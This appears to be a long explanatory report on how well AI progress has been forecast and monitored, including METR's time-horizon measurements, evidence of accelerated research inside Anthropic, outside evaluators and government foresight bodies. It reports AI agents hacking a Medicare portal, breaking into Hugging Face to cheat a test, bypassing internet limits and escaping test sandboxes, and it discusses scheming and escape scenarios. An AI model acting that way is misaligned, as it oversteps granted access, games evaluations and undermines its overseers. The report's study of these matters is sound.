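Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average pace METR reported in 2025 for the previous six years, so the typical expert seems to have expected the long-run trend to continue. This assumption was sensible, but it allowed for almost no improvement from the next model.

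The panel has begun to raise its expectations of AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, although in 2022 they had been more doubtful than experts about AI's test scores.

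### Forecasts of AI's effects

Forecasts of AI test scores are easy to check, but governments care more about AI's effects on jobs, crime and deaths. Hardly any forecasts of those effects can be checked yet, and most of the panel's are for 2030 or later.

Cybercrime will provide one of the first opportunities to check forecasts of AI's effects. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even this result will be difficult to interpret, because losses of $31 billion might be due to better AI or to more victims filing reports.

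The same survey asked for the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on the speed of progress:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the last two rows, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The panel's view of the danger therefore depends on how fast AI advances, and its members have so far tended to guess too low on questions of this kind.

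The exact question put to the panel also matters. An earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked people to predict what percentage of panel members would later choose each description as the best match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread this long and complicated question. Someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" and so answer 25%, which a reader could easily mistake for a 25% chance of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording of its document but maintained that the main findings stood. It had asked about a future vote because it can score that prediction, but cannot easily score a prediction about whether progress was "rapid".

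Even a clearly worded forecasting question may not cover the events people care about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. Most people would call that a major restriction, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

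### The forecasters who expected fast progress

If most forecasters underestimated AI, those who expected rapid progress should have done better. The most detailed test of this is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the following years almost month by month, as AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. According to a summary in the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, by September 2027 in the scenario a system called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of breakthroughs every week.

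In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, they had predicted that AI agents would score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score was about 75% that summer and about 81% by the end of the year.

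If everything continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the events the scenario predicts for September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. This estimate is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up once AI does most of the research. A small delay in reaching that point could therefore become a long one, or AI might never reach it.

Other ways of grading give a different impression. *AI Forecasting* mentions a tracker that rates 91% of the scenario's evaluated predictions as accurate, though it had assessed only 18% of them. The predictions that can be assessed first are also the easiest, since they describe a world much like the one in which the scenario was written. The tracker had not yet assessed the predictions that made the scenario famous, about AI that outdoes all human researchers and then escapes control.

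There is also some confusion about what AI 2027 predicted. Kokotajlo's team added a note in November 2025 to explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A scenario follows one path, so it can't express the chance that things will take longer, and nobody can give it a Brier score. The team deserves credit for including so many checkable numbers and then publishing a grade that counted against them.

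Predicting about one and a half times the actual pace of AI progress in 2025 was a smaller error than giving Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. But people who always expect rapid progress will seem accurate whenever progress is rapid. To show skill, they would also have to predict slow periods, or be right about particular abilities where others were wrong, and one year of one scenario isn't enough to establish that.

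### From one year to several decades

A forecaster with an excellent record over one year may be little help over fifty years. The best result for superforecasters concerns events 300 days ahead, but the year 2100 was about 28,000 days away when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended.

Long-range forecasting is difficult partly because small chances of a surprise add up. If each year there is a 95% chance that the world keeps working in the way a forecaster understands, the chance that it does so for 25 years is only 28% (0.95²⁵). Long-range forecasters also get little feedback. A person who makes a hundred forecasts a year soon finds out if she is overconfident, but someone who forecasts the year 2100 will probably never know.

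Past long-range forecasts might show how serious these problems are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for forecasts of ten years or more, but found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with, so he could not tell whether a correct forecast had been hard to make. His review shows that hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasting properly, although the review is often taken as evidence that it fails.

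*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few real tests of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders, even over the shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster with time for forecasts about borders than for those about nuclear weapons.

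This is mildly encouraging, because it means expert knowledge can remain useful for 25 years. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs large facilities, and only a few countries are plausible candidates. AI has changed much faster, and its experts have been surprised within a single year. If advanced AI resembles nuclear proliferation, for example because only a few companies can afford the necessary computers, experts might foresee the likely developers a decade ahead. They would have less reason to be confident about what people will do with it.

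The next large batch of answers from the tournament will arrive in 2030. They will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, which would be the first good evidence on whether skill at forecasting AI lasts.

### Why informed people still disagree

The gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 may have arisen because they hadn't understood each other. The institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI and gave a median 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%.

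The participants read each other's arguments, questioned experts and discussed the subject at length. Neither side moved much towards the other's view, although both had come to understand the opposing case.

They then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Each question had to have an answer by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether a testing organisation such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants said how likely they thought this was, and what they would believe about the long-term risk either way. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

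A rough calculation shows why the sceptics were so hard to persuade. To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic who reasoned consistently would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. A frightening test result might be five or ten times as likely in the first world as in the second, so the sceptic would need several such results, each adding new information.

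Despite the gap between their headline numbers, both sides thought that AI would probably become extremely powerful this century. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. They disagreed mostly about how quickly such outcomes could happen and how extreme they would be. The sceptics began with the fact that catastrophes on this scale are extraordinarily rare and that societies usually adapt. The worried group thought that something more capable than humans had no real precedent, so the rarity of past catastrophes was weak evidence about AI.

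A forecasting record can't easily settle that argument, and not all skilled forecasters are sceptical. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the two groups answered somewhat different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real disagreement. The choice of superforecasters may matter as much as the decision to consult them.

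### Where the information can improve

The case for foresight assumes that people can improve their information before they have to choose. The Good Judgment Project is strong evidence that they can for questions that resolve within a year or so. It used only volunteers, an hour of training and some arithmetic. A study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but it also found consistent errors in some of the areas with the most serious consequences (reported in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

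AI has been one of the harder subjects to forecast, but the errors look partly correctable. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on tests of ability, so a government could plan for higher scores than its advisers predict. It would have to keep checking whether forecasts are still too low, because this adjustment would itself cause errors if progress slowed. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted more progress than occurred.

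The two groups in the adversarial collaboration, however, disagreed widely about the long-term probability of catastrophe, and nothing in their records shows which was closer to the truth. Even a much smaller gap can change what someone should do. In the earlier example, a company was right to heed a test's alarm if it put the chance of danger at 20%, but right to ignore it at 2%. A minister who wants to know the risk of extinction by 2100 can therefore get several carefully reasoned estimates, but no good grounds for choosing between them.

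She would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether any AI system will be able to break into a power company's network by next summer. Forecasters have shown some skill over that period, and she could start preparing now for the answers that worry her. Their accuracy would still depend heavily on what information they were allowed to see. When the panel forecast how long a task AI could manage by the end of 2026, Anthropic had already built the model that nearly reached the forecast, and Anthropic's staff presumably had a good idea of what the model could do.

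## Who can see what is happening inside AI development?

People need to know what AI can do now to forecast its progress, but the companies that build it keep much of that information private. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and found three models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October, so anyone who judged its progress by its products was out of date.

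Monitoring is the part of foresight that deals with the present. It requires tools that measure something important and observers who can use them on the models that matter, and there are too few of both for AI.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve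 crosses 50%. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

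A model with a horizon of two hours can still fail at tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the people METR pays to do them know as little about the background as a new employee would. METR has found that AI agents do much worse when somebody judges their work as a whole.

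The measure also has a ceiling. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that the best models could already do many of them. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, where small differences in the number of tasks solved have large effects on the estimate. Suppose 20 eight-hour tasks determined the result and b was 1. A model that solved 15 would have a horizon of 24 hours, and solving two more would nearly double that to 45 hours.

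In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has been building longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive because timing a month-long task means paying several skilled people for a month each.

METR can't measure every model, either. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and in May METR had no figures for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. Older estimates are also hard to update. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

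### Epoch's capabilities index

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to overcome the ceiling by combining many tests. Its Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The index rates a model higher for doing well on difficult tests, and rates a test as difficult if only highly rated models do well on it. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never played each other.

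However, the index has no natural unit. A ten-point rise shows that models are improving, but not whether they can now break into a power company's network. The index also inherits its tests' bias towards tasks that are easy to mark.

Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single new model should hardly change the estimated trend in AI progress. Some people had taken Mythos's unusually high score in spring 2026 as a sign that progress had sped up, but Todd replied that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might just have caught up. It might also have trained a much larger model than usual, bringing forward gains that would otherwise have come later.

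By November there was better evidence of an acceleration, but it came from inside Anthropic. The company has its own version of Epoch's index, and METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

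### How much of the research AI does

If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, each new model may arrive sooner than the last. Most of the evidence outsiders have about how close this is comes from numbers that AI companies produce about themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautioned that this overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

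Anthropic has also cited a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what this would literally mean. One reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

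By October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

Even if the polls are right, the company could be only twice as fast at improving its models. Suppose 45% of the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for computers to run experiments, and AI makes the other 55% twelve times as fast. The whole process then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time.

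But the polls may well be wrong. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

These weaknesses matter because companies have based safety judgements on such surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case, and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

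METR reported roughly this in November. Anthropic's researchers were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant, but the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It acknowledged that its index might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

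METR's estimate is better evidence than the polls because it relies on test scores as well as opinions, but it covers only one company. OpenAI has announced the goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028, but that goal doesn't measure its rate of progress. A government could not use these statements to work out which company is closest to automating its research.

### From measurement to warning

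To turn a good measurement into a usable warning, people have to choose a threshold in advance, leave enough time between the threshold and the danger, find an observer who doesn't gain from a particular answer, and decide what will happen when the threshold is crossed. If they choose the threshold after seeing the result, they will be tempted to set it just above that result.

A government may have to start preparing for dangerous AI long before it arrives. Suppose that a government considers AI dangerous once its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, and needs 14 months to prepare. If horizons double every seven months, the government has to start at 40 hours, a quarter of the dangerous level, which METR can't currently measure reliably. If horizons double every four months, it has to start at about 14 hours, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already at least 16.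 In that case, a government that relied on the older seven-month doubling time would have missed the point when it should have started preparing, which came before May 2026.

Anthropic has tried to build a warning of this kind. It set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to be monitoring everything inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

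METR's November estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, commenting on the report by her METR colleagues, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

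Anthropic deserves credit for stating a threshold that others could hold it to, and for inviting METR to check. But it left open what should happen when the evidence is ambiguous. If the company had to act when the top of METR's range reached the threshold, it would act much earlier than if it could wait for the bottom to reach it. With a range as wide as 1.3 to 3, that choice may matter more than the threshold itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in response that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

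The acceleration also surprised people who follow AI professionally. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They are among the best-informed outsiders, and they changed their minds after seeing data that Anthropic already had.

### The Medicare breach

Monitoring can also fail in a single incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The incident is still instructive because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare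 breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
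| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

When an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, the longest delay was between the breach and its discovery. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its agents' past behaviour after a more serious incident in July, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The government's systems never detected it. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, and wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, and that an investigation would also look at why the government had missed the breach, according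 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A more serious breach would probably have been escalated faster once OpenAI knew about it. But that depends on someone noticing the breach, and for nearly eight weeks nobody in Canberra could have known if this one had been much worse.

After the disclosure, the Australian government set up a taskforce, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

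### When companies stopped their own work

AI companies sometimes changed their plans in 2026 because of what they saw. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

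In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access during a training run, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

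Anthropic had a similar problem when its models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions suggest that AI companies will sometimes hold back. The pauses delayed them in a competitive market, and OpenAI did not go ahead with a planned release. But most of these decisions followed a breach, so they are stronger evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they respond to forecasts. GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example of foresight, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had access to the model.

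The companies also decided for themselves what to stop, when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders mostly learned of the pauses from company announcements and leaks to newspapers. Even a company that sees a danger clearly may not slow down. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. METR found that in October his company was still improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

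### Letting outsiders in

In the same essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with about as much access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of September, the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to outside auditors.

The value of outside access depends heavily on its terms. In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI told them it had fixed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators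 had not verified the fixes and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

METR could be only somewhat more open about its November report on Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and METR said so. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement about why progress has sped up, which is the most important question.

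UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

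On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

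An evaluator with good access may still lack independence. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It also needs their permission for access, and any evaluator might hesitate to risk losing that.

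Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

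Legislation could make access compulsory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw models that failed. Anthropic had previously backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei thought these no longer went far enough. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and demand documents from the companies that supply them.

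Compulsory rules would apply to companies that never volunteered, but they still have to define what counts as reportable. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. An agent reading internal files on a statistics portal would probably not qualify. The 15 days also begin only when the company discovers the incident. A similar rule in Australia could therefore have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, but not the 54 days before its security team had a record of it.

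## What have governments and international bodies tried, and did it change decisions?

A law that requires a company to report its findings to a government doesn't ensure that the government will act on them. For decades, governments have tried to make better use of information about the future by setting up foresight units, rehearsing possible crises, running prediction markets for their staff and asking scientists for shared assessments. Most of this work was not about AI, but it is the best available guide to what officials would do with better foresight about AI.

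It is hard to observe whether decision-makers use foresight work, so it helps to look at who is supposed to receive the work from each method, when they get it and whether they have to respond.

### A foresight unit beside the planners

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began experimenting with futures work in the late 1980s, and in 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister (Centre for Strategic Futures, *Who We Are*). The Centre for Strategic Futures dates from 2009. It has only about ten staff (Johari and Wee, 2024, *Futures Thinking in the Singapore Government*), but it belongs to the same group in the prime minister's office as the teams that plan for the whole government and for subjects such as population and climate change (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2019, *Foresight for Governance in Singapore*).

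Staff at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures look for small changes that could grow, study the ones that might matter to the country and take the results to policymakers. The Centre says this work contributes to long-term masterplans and policy reviews, and that agencies use scenarios to test whether their current strategies would still work.

The Centre's response to COVID-19 shows how much effort can go into getting officials to read its work. The Centre usually looks 10 to 20 years ahead, but during the pandemic it switched to the next two to five. Kwek and Parkash describe in *Strategic foresight* how it released early versions of its analysis and kept revising them. It also wrote short briefs on single topics and made them look like ordinary policy briefs so that officials would find them familiar.

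Kwek and Parkash, who were the Centre's head and deputy head when they wrote, admit that it is difficult to attribute any single decision to the Centre's work. They believe the work led to richer discussion across government, and so to better policy. They may be right, since people will probably forget where an idea came from as it passes through several planning teams, but a foresight unit that changed nothing could give the same account.

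Comparisons between countries have not settled whether foresight changes government decisions. In a study for Britain's Government Office for Science, the School of International Futures examined foresight in eight governments, including Singapore's and Finland's. It used published literature and interviews to identify features that help bring long-term thinking into policy. The findings are useful for designing a foresight unit, but they don't show how policy would have differed without one.

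*AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports how 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries use AI, based on a mid-2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the World Economic Forum. Two-thirds already used AI in some of their work, mostly to search and summarise, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*. They named saving time most often as a benefit (39%) and worried most about whether they could trust the output. The OECD adds that public bodies face particular obstacles, such as data-security rules and unclear guidelines.

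These answers describe how practitioners work, but the survey did not measure whether their work changed any decisions. If AI halves the time it takes to write a foresight report, a unit can write twice as many, but ministers won't have any more time to read them.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

The evidence from Finland is better because outside researchers have studied its system closely. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession that had caught the country unprepared. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000 by a vote of 96 to 73, against the wishes of its Constitutional Law Committee. The Committee for the Future has 17 members, four staff and a research budget of around €70,000 a year.

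*Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) describes how the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future is meant to influence the government. Once in each four-year term, the government must publish a report on the future. The prime minister and cabinet choose the theme, which has ranged from population ageing to the future of work. The committee questions dozens of experts and writes a reply, which can include resolutions. If the full parliament approves these, they become general instructions to the government, which must report each year on what it has done about them. A resolution stays in force until the committee withdraws it, even if an election brings in a new government.

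This mechanism is strong on paper because the government must respond to the committee's work. In practice, many resolutions are so general that they concern several ministries, which makes it hard to carry them out or check progress. The committee also tends to finish its reply at the end of the parliamentary term, when other matters leave members little time to debate a long and complicated document.

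The committee has little to do with ordinary lawmaking. Between 2000 and 2018 it issued 82 formal statements to other committees, only one of which was about legislation. It published 76 reports over the same period, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy, and more than a third of them ran to well over 100 pages. Several people told Koskimaa and Raunio that the reports rarely get much attention in parliament. Few of the members Arter (2000) surveyed and interviewed for *The Model for Parliaments in the Future* thought the committee had much direct influence.

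Most of the committee's influence seems to come through its members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the study had once been members. Juha Sipilä served on the committee from 2011 to 2014 and, after becoming prime minister in 2015, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. Jyrki Katainen, a former chair who led the government from 2011 to 2014, said his time on the committee had significantly affected his political priorities. Interviewees also named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes.

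Four out of six is a lot for a committee that seats 17 of Finland's 200 members of parliament. But parties may send their rising politicians there, in which case many of them would have become prime minister anyway. The interviews are also weak evidence, because 13 of the 14 people Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed had worked in parliament or on the committee. Only one came from the prime minister's office, where much of the influence would have to show up. The entry on Finland in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, a network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology, is much more positive. It gives the committee's most important impact as "having and using visionary power", which would be hard to check.

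The committee also faces a dilemma that a similar body for AI would share. Its members are likely to divide along party lines if it takes up controversial subjects, as they do on other committees, but if it avoids such subjects, it can hold calm and well-informed discussions that outsiders can ignore. Koskimaa and Raunio think it has lasted partly because it threatens no one, and that it can be seen as a "harmless sideshow".

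Even so, other countries have copied it. By 2024, eight parliaments had a committee for the future, according to Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*. Their later study describes three ways such committees could make a difference: bringing more people into foresight work, making governments answer for their own foresight and involving the public. The researchers stress that they did not try to measure the effect on policy. They do give one good argument for basing foresight in parliament, which is that it may last longer there. One interviewee contrasted Finland with Sweden, where government-run foresight efforts had been short-lived.

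The Finnish government's four-year reporting cycle suits population ageing much better than AI. Even if the length of task that AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it will double almost seven times between reports.

### A day of AI scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa to work through several scenarios for the future of advanced AI. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the meeting.

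The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties. The first was which of five paths AI's abilities would follow by 2030, ranging from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The second was whether people could control AI reliably, and the third was whether the frontier would have many developers, a few or only one. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations as their scenarios.

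| Scenario for 2030 | What has happened | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | AI is barely better than in 2026, but easier to control and much more widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious precipice | AI beats people at many tasks and may be one discovery away from matching them at all of them | Mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence | War between them |
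| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody can control it | Human extinction |

Participants received a background paper in advance. They split into groups to discuss what each scenario would mean for national security and what governments could do about it, then met again to compare conclusions. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, which makes it easier for an intelligence official to speak freely.

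Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing for a full range of futures, including one in which somebody builds superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They also recommend international monitoring of AI's abilities, protection for whistleblowers, emergency plans, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown.

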